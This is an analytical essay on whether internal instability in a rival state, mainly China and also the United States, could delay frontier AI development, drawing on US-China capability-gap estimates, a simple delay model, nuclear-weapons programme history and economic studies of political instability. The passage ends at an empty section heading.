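# Whether a rival state's internal instability can slow its frontier AI development

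## What would count as instability slowing an AI programme?

Frontier AI models are the most capable AI systems at a given time. American companies, chiefly OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have built the leading ones so far, and Chinese companies such as DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba and Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI) follow some months behind. The American and Chinese governments both see the technology as a source of economic and military power, so each has reason to care how fast the other is moving. Instability at home, such as a purge, a banking crisis, an exodus of researchers or a failing power grid, could delay a rival's laboratories without anyone abroad doing anything, and a government that expected this might think it had time to spare.

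Most analysts write from the American side and treat China as the rival. The definitions below apply equally to the United States, which is China's rival and has internal troubles of its own.

### What a programme needs, and how trouble reaches it

A frontier AI programme is the people, chips, electricity, money and organisations that a state's companies or agencies use to build the most capable models. Researchers first run many small experiments to learn which methods and data make a model better. They then commit thousands of chips, for weeks or months, to a training run that produces the finished model, which is a very long list of numbers called weights.

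Both parts use compute, the processing power that specialised chips supply. Anthropic's *2028* (2026), a policy paper on the contest with China, ranks compute as the most important input, ahead of talent, energy, data and capital. It argues that capability has risen with compute for more than a decade, and that researchers need compute even to find more efficient methods, because they do so by experiment. Anthropic competes with the Chinese laboratories and argues for tighter limits on their chips, so the ranking serves its interests, but the paper also cites executives at those laboratories who name chips as their main constraint. A shock to chip supply takes effect slowly, because the chips already in the data centre keep running. The laboratory has to train its next model later or with less compute than it had planned.

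A power failure stops AI training at once, but training software saves its progress at intervals, so a one-day blackout delays training by roughly a day. Only a lasting electricity shortage causes a longer delay, mainly by keeping new data centres from opening.

Researchers decide which experiments are worth running. They also remember which ones failed, and they seldom write this down. If they emigrate, go to prison, or spend their weeks proving their loyalty, the programme chooses its experiments less well, even though its chips keep running.

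AI funding comes from different sources in the United States and China. Stanford University's AI Index counted $285.9 billion of private AI investment in the United States and $12.4 billion in China, according to The Next Web's *Stanford's AI Index finds China has nearly closed the performance gap* (2026), but that count excludes state money. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), a group of American politicians arguing against Chinese AI, describes Chinese developers that run heavy losses and depend on state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised compute. A stock-market panic would presumably affect the American programme first, while a crisis in public finances would affect the Chinese one first.

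Finally, a programme needs steady direction, meaning managers and officials who keep to one aim long enough to build a model. A deliberate change of aim is easy to mistake for a breakdown. Kyle Chan told a House committee in April 2026 that Chinese policymakers want AI spread through manufacturing, health care and government services, and are not aiming at artificial general intelligence (a system that could do most of what people can). If Beijing moved chips from frontier training to factory software because it preferred that use, Chinese frontier models would arrive later, but instability would not be the cause.

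A programme is also more than any one company. *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three leading American firms with a changing group of dozens of strong Chinese laboratories. Gul is writing about competition, but the point also applies to shocks. The arrest of a founder could ruin one Chinese laboratory and barely slow the national programme, while the same event at one of the three American firms would remove a much larger share of the American programme. Having many laboratories gives no such protection against a shock to something they all share, such as the grid or the supply of chips.

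### Trouble at home and pressure from abroad

Internal instability means disorder inside a state that disrupts its normal functioning, such as unrest, purges, a contested succession, an economic crisis, skilled people leaving the country, or infrastructure breaking down. It doesn't include ordinary problems such as staff departures and late equipment deliveries. Every laboratory has these, so a definition that included them would count every country as unstable all the time.

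*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) mostly uses "instability" to mean the danger of conflict between states. Anthropic comes closer to the domestic sense when it lists "resilience", the ability to keep political stability through the economic changes AI brings, as one of four fronts in the contest between the United States and China, but it then writes about chips instead.

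Export controls, the legal limits that the United States and its allies place on selling advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China, do not meet the definition because they are foreign pressure. They still belong in the inquiry because the chip shortage they create leaves China's programme less able to absorb other disruptions. When a data centre loses power, for example, a laboratory can move its training run if it has spare chips, but otherwise it has to stop some of its work. So if a Chinese model is delayed in a year of both unrest and chip shortage, attributing the whole delay to the unrest overstates the effect of the unrest.

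### Later, slower, or never

A shock that reaches model development can have three outcomes, which people who hope a rival will stumble tend to confuse. In a temporary delay, the programme recovers its old pace but reaches each new capability some months later than it would have. In a lasting slowdown, the pace drops and stays down because the best people or the investors have left for good, and the delay grows every year. Abandonment, where the companies or the state give up on reaching the frontier, is the only outcome that takes the rival out of the competition.

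Strictly speaking, delay is how much later a programme reaches a given capability than it would have without the disruption. Nobody can observe it directly, because the undisturbed programme never existed. Lead is the time between one side reaching a capability and the other side reaching it. A programme can be delayed while its lead grows, if the other side is slowed even more. It can also fall behind its rivals without being delayed. *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that Moonshot AI's model Kimi K3 ranked third in the world on the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis's index in July 2026 and ninth by mid-September. Anthropic, OpenAI, Meta and SpaceXAI had released newer models, so the drop does not imply that Moonshot slowed down.

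A delay of, say, four months therefore means little by itself. It could be most of a lead or a small part of one, depending on the present gap.

### How far apart the two countries are

The most direct national comparison comes from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress. Its Capabilities Index combines many tests into one score. From 2023 to December 2025, every model at the frontier of that index was American, and Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, ranging from four to 14 months.

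DeepSeek-V3.2, for example, was released on 1 December 2025 and scored 144.6 on the index. OpenAI's o3 had scored 146.8 in mid-April, seven and a half months earlier. This measure of the lag is imprecise, because Epoch AI's uncertainty range for the DeepSeek model runs from 141 to 147. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier has advanced by 14 points a year since September 2024, so that range alone equals about five months of progress.

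Measurements of 2026 models show a similar gap. An evaluation in the spring by the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US government's AI testing body, put DeepSeek's V4 about eight months behind the leading American models. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) found that model, released in June 2026, about as capable overall as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released in December 2025. CAISI gives no figure in months, but the release dates are six months apart. The most recent estimate, from late November, is Epoch's, which puts Z.ai's GLM-5.3 six to seven months behind Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Ahmed (2026), who reports it in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, warns that the gap may grow to nine months. Six to seven months is probably the best single estimate at present, though five or eight would not be obviously wrong.

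Part of the remaining disagreement is political. CAISI has said the gap is widening, but The Decoder, a technology news site, objected that the agency likely has a political agenda and that independent measurements show the gap roughly constant. The disagreement also comes partly from the choice of test. GLM-5.2 matched or nearly matched the American models on CAISI's mathematics problems, where every model scored above 94%. But on PortBench, a private software test that no developer could have trained on, it scored 42% against 78% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. Interconnects' *GLM-5.3* points out that laboratories everywhere tune their models to public tests, and judges GLM-5.3 likely to be narrower than its American competitors.

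Three other kinds of figure often turn up in this debate and need care.

The first compares open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed ones, which customers can use only through the developer's service. In May 2026 Epoch AI estimated that the best open-weight models had been an average of four months behind the best closed ones since January. Chinese companies make many of the strongest open models, but this is not a comparison of countries. On the same page, Epoch gives the average gap as eight index points, which at 14 points a year would be nearly seven months. The two estimates may differ because the frontier moves in jumps.

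On cyber tasks, GLM-5.2 was level with a four-month-old American model in CAISI's tests. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) estimated in July 2026 that two Chinese models were four to seven months behind, on cyber tasks only. The House Homeland Security Committee goes further and says the assumption of a safe six-month gap "no longer holds" in cybersecurity. Its evidence is an American developer's report in September that Z.ai's newest model could build complete exploits about as well as Mythos Preview, which Anthropic had judged too dangerous for general release five months earlier. That suggests a gap only slightly shorter than six months. A model with a high general ranking can also be weak at cyber tasks. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) tested Kimi K3 on 41 software vulnerabilities and found that it never gained full control of the target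 program, whereas the best American models did so on 20 of the 41 on average.

Gaps between models are also measured in test scores, but these don't show how far behind a model is in time. *US lead in AI over China narrows after DeepSeek gains* (The Business Times, 2026) cites a Bloomberg Intelligence finding that the best Chinese model was only 3% behind on the LiveBench test in October, down from 9% in May. On a test where all the strong models score close to full marks, a model can be half a year behind and score only two or three points lower.

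Single releases also move opinion more than they should. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (July 2026) reported that Kimi K3 might have wiped out a lead that American officials had put at six to 12 months, but by September the model ranked ninth.

### The arithmetic of a delay

Take a programme's normal pace as one month of progress per month. A shock removes a share *s* of that pace for *d* months. During the shock the programme makes (1 − *s*) × *d* months of progress where it would have made *d*, so it ends up *s* × *d* months behind where it would have been. If it later regains *r* months, by working faster than normal or by copying, what remains is

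delay = *s* × *d* − *r*

Suppose a crisis slows a programme by 30% for a year. The delay is 0.3 × 12 = 3.6 months. If the programme later makes up half of that, the delay falls to 1.8 months. The table compares both delays with an American lead of seven months, the upper end of the newest estimate, and assumes that the country without the shock carries on as before.

| Where the shock falls (30% of pace for 12 months) | American lead afterwards |
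|---|---|
| Nowhere | 7.0 months |
| China, nothing regained | 10.6 months |
| China, half regained | 8.8 months |
| United States, nothing regained | 3.4 months |
| United States, half regained | 5.2 months |
| Both countries, nothing regained | 7.0 months |

On these numbers, a year of serious disorder in China would lengthen the seven-month American lead by about half at most, leaving it short of the 12 to 24 months that Anthropic hopes American policy could secure. The change would also be hard to detect, because the gap has varied between four and 14 months since 2023. The same year of disorder in the United States would cut the lead by about half. Eliminating the lead would take a 30% slowdown in American development lasting almost two years, or a complete halt lasting seven months.

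The same formula applies to a permanent slowdown, except that *d* keeps growing. A programme that runs 10% slower permanently is 3.6 months behind after three years, the same delay as in the example, and it continues to fall further behind. In the long run, a small permanent slowdown causes more delay than a large temporary one, which is a reason to ask whether the people and money lost in any crisis return afterwards.

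The weak point of the formula is *s*, because it stands for lost pace, while an observer can count only lost inputs. A laboratory that loses 30% of its staff might lose 5% of its pace if those people worked on side projects, or most of it if they were the few who knew how to keep a large training run from failing. The capability gap that a given delay represents also varies. At 14 index points a year, 3.6 months is about four points. If progress accelerates, as Anthropic expects now that AI systems help to build their successors, the same 3.6 months will represent a larger gap.

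### How a follower regains time

The term *r* is likely to be larger for the side that is behind. The leader has to find out what works, and most of what it tries fails. A follower can read the published methods and skip those failures. Even when a company publishes nothing, others learn from the release of its model that such a model can be built.

Open-weight models offer a bigger shortcut. A laboratory that has lost half a year to a crisis can download the best open model and continue from there instead of repeating the training it missed. CAISI downloaded the weights of GLM-5.2 from a public website and tested the model on its own servers, and a struggling laboratory with enough chips could do the same. If open models are only about four months behind the closed frontier, they roughly limit how far behind such a laboratory can fall. That limit is less reliable for China as a whole. CAISI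 judged GLM-5.2, a Chinese model, probably the most capable open model at its release, so Chinese laboratories would be relying partly on each other's work, and a shock that hit them all would also set back the models they could fall back on. Anthropic also observes that Chinese companies seem to be starting to keep their best models to themselves.

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. The follower sends the stronger model many questions and trains its own model to give similar answers, which is far cheaper than discovering the same abilities from scratch. In September 2026 the FBI, the National Security Agency and the US cybersecurity agency accused Chinese developers of aggressively distilling American models, The Korea Times reported. The House Homeland Security Committee describes networks of proxies and fraudulent accounts used to do this. The committee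 attributes much of China's progress to distillation, while Robert Lea of Bloomberg Intelligence, in a report carried by The Business Times, credits growing expertise and skill in fitting models to domestic chips. The accusations come from American agencies and politicians, and from American companies that lose business to the cheaper models, so the larger claims deserve some scepticism. Whatever its exact share of China's progress, distillation helps the follower after a shock.

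All three routes get easier as the follower falls further behind, because it has more finished work to copy. If copying closes a tenth of the remaining extra lag each month, half of a 3.6-month delay is gone in less than seven months. The tenth is only an assumption, and it could shrink. Ahmed lists an American crackdown on distillation among the pressures now on Chinese laboratories. A follower that has lost access to stronger models has to make up lost time through its own research, about as fast as anyone else could.

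Copying a model does little to help a follower surpass it, and a leader has nobody ahead of it to copy. If a domestic crisis set the United States back 3.6 months, American companies could still copy one another, but the country would have to make up most of that time through original work.

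## Did past weapons programmes survive upheaval at home?

No state has gone through a famine, a purge or a revolution while building frontier AI, so any estimate of how much such a crisis would slow the work has to draw on other programmes. Nuclear weapons projects are probably the closest match, because they needed scarce specialists, heavy industry and a government willing to pay for years before seeing a result. Several governments kept these projects going through severe crises at home, including China, whose project went through two in 12 years.

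### Building a bomb through a famine

China's leaders decided to build nuclear weapons on 15 January 1955, at a meeting where scientists showed them samples of newly discovered Chinese uranium. They counted on the Soviet Union for much of the technology, and in October 1957 Moscow agreed to supply a prototype bomb but never delivered it. Shen and Xia (2012), in *Between Aid and Restriction*, attribute the reversal to Mao Zedong's foreign policy, above all his decision in 1958 to shell an island held by Taiwan without consulting the Soviets. In June 1959 the Soviet leadership wrote that it was withholding the prototype. By 23 August 1960 all the Soviet specialists in China's nuclear industry had gone home, taking important blueprints with them.

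Moscow had promised help with 30 nuclear industrial projects. Only nine were complete in September 1960, and nine had to close entirely for lack of Soviet equipment and materials. Chinese engineers who had not yet mastered the key technology often had to start over.

China's loss of its foreign supplier was an external shock, but it coincided with a domestic catastrophe. The Great Leap Forward, Mao's attempt from 1958 to industrialise China very rapidly by mass mobilisation, ended in a famine that killed tens of millions of people. *Physics in China in the Context of the Cold War, 1949-1976* (Wang, 2010) describes an economic crisis so deep that it threatened the bomb and missile projects too. Marshal Nie Rongzhen, the vice-premier who ran them, argued that they would deter China's enemies and improve its conventional weapons. He won because he had the backing of Mao, who had caused the crisis,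 so the projects depended on one man's judgement when they were most vulnerable.

Nie then began improving scientists' working conditions. He found that local party committees were treating scientists like technicians and even ordering them to do physical labour in the countryside. In July 1961 the party issued his Fourteen Points, instructing officials to trust scientists politically and guaranteeing scientists five days of each six-day week for their own work. Wang attributes this to national security needs rather than any softening of ideology.

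The government also concentrated people and materials. It moved senior physicists into the bomb project full time, and in 1960 the Chinese Academy of Sciences became one of the four agencies with the highest priority in the national allocation of materials. By 1966 the academy's office for weapons work controlled 47 institutes and nearly half of the academy's scientists and engineers. From November 1962 a commission of seven vice-premiers and seven ministers, led by Premier Zhou Enlai, pushed forward work on the first test. Some 30,000 people worked at Factory 221, the weapons base in the remote north-west, according to the Los Angeles Times' *'Factory' emerges from cloud of secrecy*, and most did not know what their work was for.

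China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964, nine years and nine months after deciding to build one and a little over five years after the letter from Moscow. In 1959 the ministry in charge planned for a breakthrough in three years, mastery of the technology in five and a stockpile of bombs in eight. The project kept roughly to that timetable, even though the worst of the famine came after the ministry set it.

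Nobody knows how much sooner China would have tested a bomb if the country had been calmer. Shen and Xia conclude that losing Soviet help hampered progress and may have postponed the test, but they give no figure. They also think China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the aid it had received before the break with Moscow. Hecker (2026), in *A Personal Perspective of U.S.-China Nuclear Science and Security Cooperation*, judges that the break set the Chinese project on a successful course that it would have been unlikely to follow while relying on Soviet help.

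The two views are more compatible than they seem. By 1960 Soviet experts had trained some 260 Chinese specialists and laid the foundations of an industry, which the Chinese scientists who then took charge could build on. If Soviet help had ended in 1955, the programme would presumably have suffered far more.

### The hydrogen bomb and the Red Guards

The second crisis was the Cultural Revolution, which Mao launched in May 1966 to remove his rivals. Student militants known as Red Guards and other "rebels" seized control of institutions and attacked officials, teachers and scientists. China tested a hydrogen bomb during this upheaval, sooner after its first atomic bomb than any earlier nuclear power had. On its face, this is strong evidence that a weapons programme can succeed despite political chaos.

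China tested its first hydrogen bomb in 1967, during the Cultural Revolution, but it had chosen the design before the upheaval began in 1966. The test is therefore weaker evidence that a weapons programme can survive upheaval than its date suggests. *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* (Zhang 2024) reconstructs the timetable from Chinese memoirs and official histories. In February 1965 the government set 1968 as the target for a first test. That autumn the physicist Yu Min and more than 50 colleagues spent nearly 100 days in Shanghai, running a computer around the clock. In early November their calculations confirmed the central idea of using the energy of an atomic bomb to compress the hydrogen fuel before it burned. The deputy minister in charge adopted the new design in December.

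The Cultural Revolution began in May 1966, while China was developing its hydrogen bomb. Work on the first test device soon fell behind schedule, and the designers did not settle the final plan until November. They still tested it on 28 December, within the period they had originally set. The full-scale test was due at the end of 1967 or the beginning of 1968, but the scientists brought it forward because they thought France might test a hydrogen bomb first. An aircraft dropped the bomb on 17 June 1967.

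The Cultural Revolution was only 13 months old when the hydrogen bomb project finished, and the hardest theoretical work was done before the upheaval began. Yu Min later said that the quick decision in December 1965 had kept the Cultural Revolution from delaying the programme. If the Red Guards had appeared a year earlier, the Shanghai group might never have had its 100 days of work. Zhang also reports that the race with France eased the quarrels that had begun to divide the theorists.

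The scientists also had protectors in Zhou and Nie, who took the institutes doing weapons work out of the Academy of Sciences, where rebels had seized control, and put them under a military commission. Kulacki (2015), in *Red Guards and Nuclear Missiles*, adds that Nie asked Zhou for an order banning wall posters, mass protests and "struggle sessions" (public denunciations) inside the nuclear complex. In the autumn of 1966, Red Guards were commandeering trains all over China, and the managers of the base in Qinghai province feared they would take the one that was to carry warheads to a missile test. The managers called Zhou and begged him to prevent it.

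These measures did not always work. In June 1968 attackers beat to death Yao Tongbin, who directed research on materials for the space programme, and Zhou then ordered armed guards for several hundred scientists and engineers. Nie himself had to write two self-criticisms to Mao, confessing that he had put modernisation ahead of revolution. The CIA's *The Fate of China's Intellectual Community During the Cultural Revolution* reported damage to nuclear installations and the arrest of three leading scientists, including Qian Sanqiang, the head of the atomic energy institute. Foreign intelligence on China was thin in those years, so the details may be wrong, but the report is a useful corrective to heroic accounts.

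Zhou and Nie saved the weapons complex, but most of the rest of Chinese science collapsed. Rebels stopped virtually all research at the Academy of Sciences. Of its 170 senior scientists in the Beijing area, 131 came under attack. Across the academy, 106 scientists died as a result of political repression.

The Cultural Revolution probably slowed China's weapons programme eventually. Atomic Archive's *Chinese Becomes A Nuclear Nation* states that the programme was disrupted less than other fields but slowed in later years, though it gives no figures. The record of the DF-5, China's first intercontinental missile, is consistent with this. It first flew in 1971 and did not complete a full-range test until 1980, though technical problems would explain some of that interval in any country. A programme can rely for a while on the people and ideas it already has, so the damage to universities and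 basic research shows up later, when it needs new ones.

Much of this story also rests on Chinese accounts that nobody can check. Kulacki, who relies on them, warns that the state authorised them and that the archives behind them remain closed. People who took part in a national success are also likely to remember overcoming obstacles more readily than losing years to them.

Accounts also differ on who deserves the credit. *Why Was The Chinese Nuclear Program So Efficient?* credits the party's political support, good organisation, and party and army institutions that protected the project from Mao's interventions. But Mao's backing had saved the project during the famine. The scientists seem to have needed a leader who badly wanted the bomb and left the physics to them.

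### Soviet purges and a North Korean famine

Stalin's police badly damaged Soviet physics and engineering in 1937 and 1938. They wrecked the institute in Kharkiv, one of the country's best centres of nuclear research, and shot the low-temperature physicist Lev Shubnikov. Lev Landau, perhaps the most gifted Soviet theorist, spent a year in prison. The police also executed the two heads of the main rocket institute and sent Sergei Korolev, who later put the first satellite into orbit, to a labour camp.

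The Soviet Union nevertheless tested an atomic bomb on 29 August 1949, four years after Stalin ordered an all-out effort. That was faster than China, but the purge had peaked more than seven years before the effort began, which left time to train replacements. Most of the surviving scientists were also still available. Landau worked on the bomb's calculations, and Korolev designed rockets in a prison bureau before his release. Unlike the physicists Nazi Germany dismissed, they couldn't leave and work for a rival.

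Espionage made up for much of the remaining loss. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist in the American project, gave the Soviets the design of the plutonium bomb, and their first bomb closely copied it. The Soviet Union again had the advantage of following another country, so the case is weak evidence of how its physicists would have fared if they had been working at the frontier when the arrests came.

The bomb gave physicists some protection in later campaigns. According to David Holloway's history *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), party ideologues planned a 1949 conference to condemn relativity and quantum mechanics as bourgeois. The bomb project's scientific director warned that there could be no bomb without those theories, and Stalin cancelled the conference. He reportedly added that the state could always shoot the physicists later. Soviet geneticists had no weapon to offer, and the party had suppressed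 their field in 1948. Wang sees the same pattern in China, where scientists were safer as long as the state needed what they were making.

North Korea's famine of the mid-1990s killed at least several hundred thousand people, and some estimates exceed two million. The government gave the army and the weapons industry priority for the remaining resources. In August 1998, near the end of the famine, it fired a long-range rocket over Japan, and at about the same time it was acquiring uranium enrichment technology from Pakistan.

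But diplomacy makes it almost impossible to measure how much the famine slowed North Korea's bomb programme. In October 1994 the country had agreed with the United States to freeze plutonium production in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors, and the freeze lasted until late 2002. A first nuclear test in 2006 largely failed, and a second in 2009 was more successful. The eight-year freeze delayed the programme far more visibly than the famine did, although a government with a healthier economy might have been less interested in the fuel oil. We can conclude that mass starvation did not make North Korea abandon the bomb, but not that it caused no delay.

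### The projects that stalled

In *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, Hymans (2012) uses 17 projects since 1942 to test whether any determined state can build a bomb, as the successes of China, the Soviet Union and North Korea might suggest. He times each project from the government's decision to build a bomb until the first successful test, the deployment of weapons without a test, or the government's decision to give up.

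All seven projects that began before 1970 succeeded, in about seven years on average. Of the ten that began in 1970 or later, only three had succeeded when Hymans wrote, and those three took about 17 years. If technology were the main obstacle, one would expect the later projects to have done better, since the basic physics was by then public knowledge. Most of the later states had also run a research reactor for years before they started, which the first nuclear powers had not.

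The table lists Hymans's figures for the ten later projects alongside each state's membership of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Under this treaty, in force since 1970, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections.

| State | Start | Years taken | Outcome | Treaty member |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned | From 1975 |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned | From 1975 |
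| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Succeeded | Never |
| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Succeeded | From 1991 |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned | From 1970 |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned | From 1998 |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Succeeded | 1985 to 2003 |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned | From 1970 |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 when Hymans wrote | Open | From 1970 |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned | From 1970 |

Hymans argues that building a bomb takes thousands of people doing exacting work for years, and that they do it well only if their superiors respect their professional judgement. Strong state institutions have rules and established careers that limit how far a ruler can interfere in a laboratory. Where institutions are weak, he can replace its managers with relatives, set impossible deadlines or change the technology on a whim. The scientists then learn to please him instead of telling him what has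 gone wrong, so his attempts to hurry the project slow it down.

Hymans's main example is Iraq. A bomb needs uranium with a much higher share of the isotope uranium-235 than natural ore contains, and in the 1980s Iraqi scientists were slowly learning to separate that isotope with electromagnets. *You Can't Always Get What You Want* (Hibbs 2013), a review of Hymans's book, describes how Hussein Kamel, a cousin of Saddam Hussein, took over the project in May 1987. He replaced the electromagnets with centrifuges, which separate the isotopes by spinning uranium gas at great speed, and threatened scientists who could not meet his deadlines. To save time he bought equipment on the black market, which exposed the project to foreign scrutiny. By the end of the Gulf War in 1991, Iraq had spent about a billion dollars, and the centrifuges had produced no enriched uranium.

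Yugoslavia's nuclear weapons programme failed more quietly. Its leader, Josip Broz Tito, had started a nuclear energy programme in the 1940s, but it was badly organised and many of its scientists left for the West. When India tested a nuclear device in 1974, Tito ordered his generals to produce one too. They never did, and Yugoslavia gave up in 1987.

Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares Iraq with Libya, drawing on documents and interviews with scientists from both countries. She agrees with Hymans that the programmes' problems stemmed from weak institutions, but she puts more weight on the rulers' inability to manage the work. Saddam Hussein and Muammar Gaddafi had weakened their own states to protect themselves from rivals, and then lacked the institutions to plan a complicated project or monitor its progress. Hymans typically blames too much interference from the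 top, while Braut-Hegghammer often blames too little competent supervision.

She also sees a large difference between the two countries. Iraq still had working ministries and many trained engineers, and she thinks it came close to a bomb. Libya never came close. Gaddafi had dismantled much of the ordinary administration, and his engineers could make little use of the centrifuge parts he bought from a Pakistani smuggling network. Much of the equipment was still in its crates when he gave up the project in 2003.

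Neither book is really about sudden disorder. Gaddafi's rule lasted four decades and his project achieved nothing in 33 years, while China, which suffered two of the worst upheavals of the century, had its bomb in under ten. If the management theory is even partly right, the effect of a crisis depends largely on whether it disrupts work inside the laboratory. Famine and riots elsewhere did limited harm as long as Nie could keep competent people working on a stable plan, whereas an incompetent favourite in charge could do more damage even in a calm year.

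### Does the pattern prove the theory?

The most obvious other difference between the ten later projects and the first seven is the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, which came into force in the same year that the success rate fell. Pakistan, South Africa and Brazil stayed outside the treaty throughout their projects, and two of the three succeeded. The other seven states were members for at least part of the time, and of these only North Korea succeeded, after it had left the treaty. Members had to hide their work from inspectors and buy parts in secret, which would slow down even a well-run project. Hymans judges that the treaty can't explain the whole pattern. The comparison is also flawed, because states determined to get the bomb had a reason not to join. Still, ten cases are too few to separate the effect of the treaty from the effect of bad management.

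Poverty is a weaker alternative explanation. Later proliferators were poorer on average than the United States or Britain, but China and India were very poor when they began and succeeded in nine and ten years respectively. Libya made almost no progress despite its oil money.

The averages depend heavily on individual cases. The three later successes took five, 18 and 29 years, so the average of 17 is close only to Pakistan's figure. Without North Korea, it falls to 11 and a half. South Africa succeeded in five years, a period that included the Soweto uprising of 1976. Its case counts against the views that later projects were bound to be slow and that unrest stops them.

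Hymans warns that every list of weapons projects is unreliable, because governments hide their decisions and researchers disagree about what counts as a project. He removed Argentina from the data set he used and added Syria and a Yugoslav project, but these changes hardly affect the result, since the original list would give three successes out of nine. The start dates are uncertain too. The Soviet project is counted from 1945, but a small project was already running in 1943, so the four years it took could just as well be six.

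Some of the failures also had little to do with weak institutions. South Korea stopped under American pressure. In 2007 Israel bombed the suspected reactor on which Syria's project depended. Iraq is counted as a failure after nine years, the time China needed to succeed, but a lost war and the inspections that followed ended its attempt. Hymans and Braut-Hegghammer seem to disagree about whether Iraq would otherwise have had a bomb by the mid-1990s. Libya and Yugoslavia are clearer examples of weak institutions causing failure, but they are only two cases.

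The record is also biased towards programmes that succeeded. People remember the Chinese, Soviet and North Korean bombs because they worked, and historians have written far more about them than about projects that ended early. Iran's nuclear power programme is an example of what such a record can miss. A West German company was building two large reactors at Bushehr when the revolution came in 1979. The company left, a war with Iraq followed, and the first reactor did not supply electricity until 2011. The revolution plainly helped to cause this very long delay, although a power station is not a weapon and, at least in the early years, did not have the priority a bomb would have had. Hymans's list omits this case because he dates the start of Iran's weapons project to 1985. Any list that starts with decisions to build a bomb will leave out plans that a crisis ended before anyone made that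 decision.

Past weapons programmes suggest that a government can usually keep a project going through turmoil at home if it treats the project as vital and can still direct food, people and materials to it. They provide much less evidence about how long the turmoil delays the work.

### Why an AI programme may behave differently

The Chinese state ran its own bomb programme, so Nie could move physicists between institutes and Zhou could post soldiers to guard them. Private companies build most frontier AI models, and a government would first have to decide that they were worth protecting in a crisis. If Beijing puts everyday uses of AI first, as Chan argues, the frontier laboratories may not get the exemptions that the bomb-builders had. Washington would find it hard to protect a company from a financial panic, and it can't order researchers to stay in their jobs. However, private ownership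 offers some protection against the problem that Hymans describes, because a ruler's cousin can't as easily take over a private firm and change its research plan.

AI companies are also funded differently from weapons programmes. China's bomb project needed no customers, and the state kept paying for it while the economy collapsed. AI companies need investors who expect a return, or a government willing to replace them. Investors can withdraw in weeks, and a country suffering famine or civil conflict would buy few AI services. An economic crisis that a weapons project could survive might therefore directly harm a commercial laboratory.

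China mined its own uranium, and after 1960 it had to learn to make what the Soviet Union no longer sold it. That was hard, but the technology it needed did not change, and a uranium plant of 1950s design was good enough for a bomb in 1964. Chinese AI companies rely partly on foreign chips and chipmaking machines, which improve every year. If they learned to match an older foreign product, they would still be behind the current one.

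AI laboratories may recover faster than weapons scientists did, because so much of the field is public. When the Chinese bomb designers got stuck in 1964, they borrowed every issue of the New York Times and Pravda since 1945 from the Beijing library. According to Zhang, they found only one sentence, which said that the hydrogen bomb had come from a brilliant idea of the physicist Edward Teller. An AI laboratory would rarely have so little published work to draw on, so setbacks would probably last less time in AI than they did in nuclear weapons programmes.

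The largest difference is that a bomb programme has an endpoint and AI development does not. China tested its first atomic bomb 19 years after the United States and still became a nuclear power, because a bomb doesn't lose its value when a rival has had one for longer. AI models improve every few months, so by the time a late laboratory reaches a given level, its rivals have moved past it. The length of a delay therefore matters as much for an AI programme as whether the programme survives, but historians of the bomb mostly measure time in years. If the disorder of 1966 had delayed the Chinese designers by three months, Hymans's data, which record whole years, would not show it. In AI, three months is about half of the present gap between the United States and China.

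## How do unrest and political crises affect AI development?

Economists have far more cases to study than historians of nuclear weapons, because most countries have had some political upheaval since 1950. They usually measure the damage in lost economic growth. AI research is a small part of any economy, so their figures give only a rough idea of how much a crisis would harm it.

### What instability costs an economy

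*Political Instability and Economic Growth* (Alesina, Özler and colleagues, 1996) covers 113 countries from 1950 to 1982. It defines instability as the likelihood that the government will change, whether by election, coup or the collapse of a coalition. Growth was significantly lower in countries and periods where that likelihood was high.

Slow growth can also bring governments down, so a correlation between instability and slow growth does not show which causes the other. In an earlier version of the paper, Alesina, Ozler and colleagues (1992) addressed this by estimating two equations together, one for growth and one for changes of government. The growth equation included primary-school enrolment, which should directly affect only growth, and the other included earlier government changes and cabinet reshuffles, which should directly affect only instability. Instability still reduced growth,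 though the result was statistically weaker when the data began in 1960. Slow growth did not make ordinary changes of government more likely in the same year, but it made coups more likely.

Other economists had used the same technique on coups and found no loss of growth. Alesina and colleagues attributed the difference mainly to the choice of control variables, so the result depends partly on the model's design.

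Aisen and Veiga (2013) estimate that one more cabinet change a year (a new premier, or new ministers in at least half the posts) lowers annual economic growth by about 2.4 percentage points. Their paper, *How does political instability affect economic growth?*, uses data from up to 169 countries, grouped into five-year periods from 1960 to 2004. To separate cause from effect, they used each country's past data to predict its present instability. Most of the loss came through slower productivity growth, and less through lower investment or schooling.

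The newest estimate, from *Political Fragility* (Aya and Tucker, 2026), covers only coups. The paper compared countries that had a coup with other countries, weighted to resemble them. A coup cut growth by about 2.3 percentage points in the same year, and by about five points in total over the next five years. Economic sanctions were an important reason in many cases, so part of the loss came from abroad.

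These are serious losses for a country, but the same percentage loss of pace would barely delay an AI programme. Losing 2.3% of its pace for 12 months would put a programme about eight days behind, and losing 5% for five years would put it three months behind. To change the race by itself, a political crisis would have to harm AI laboratories much more than it harms the average business.

Instability might slow a rival's AI development, and the growth studies can't rule that out. Their measures also fit China and the United States poorly. Mao and Zhou both stayed in office until they died in 1976, so the Cultural Revolution would hardly register as a change of government, but every American election that gives the White House to the other party counts as a major change.

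### Threats from abroad and quarrels at home

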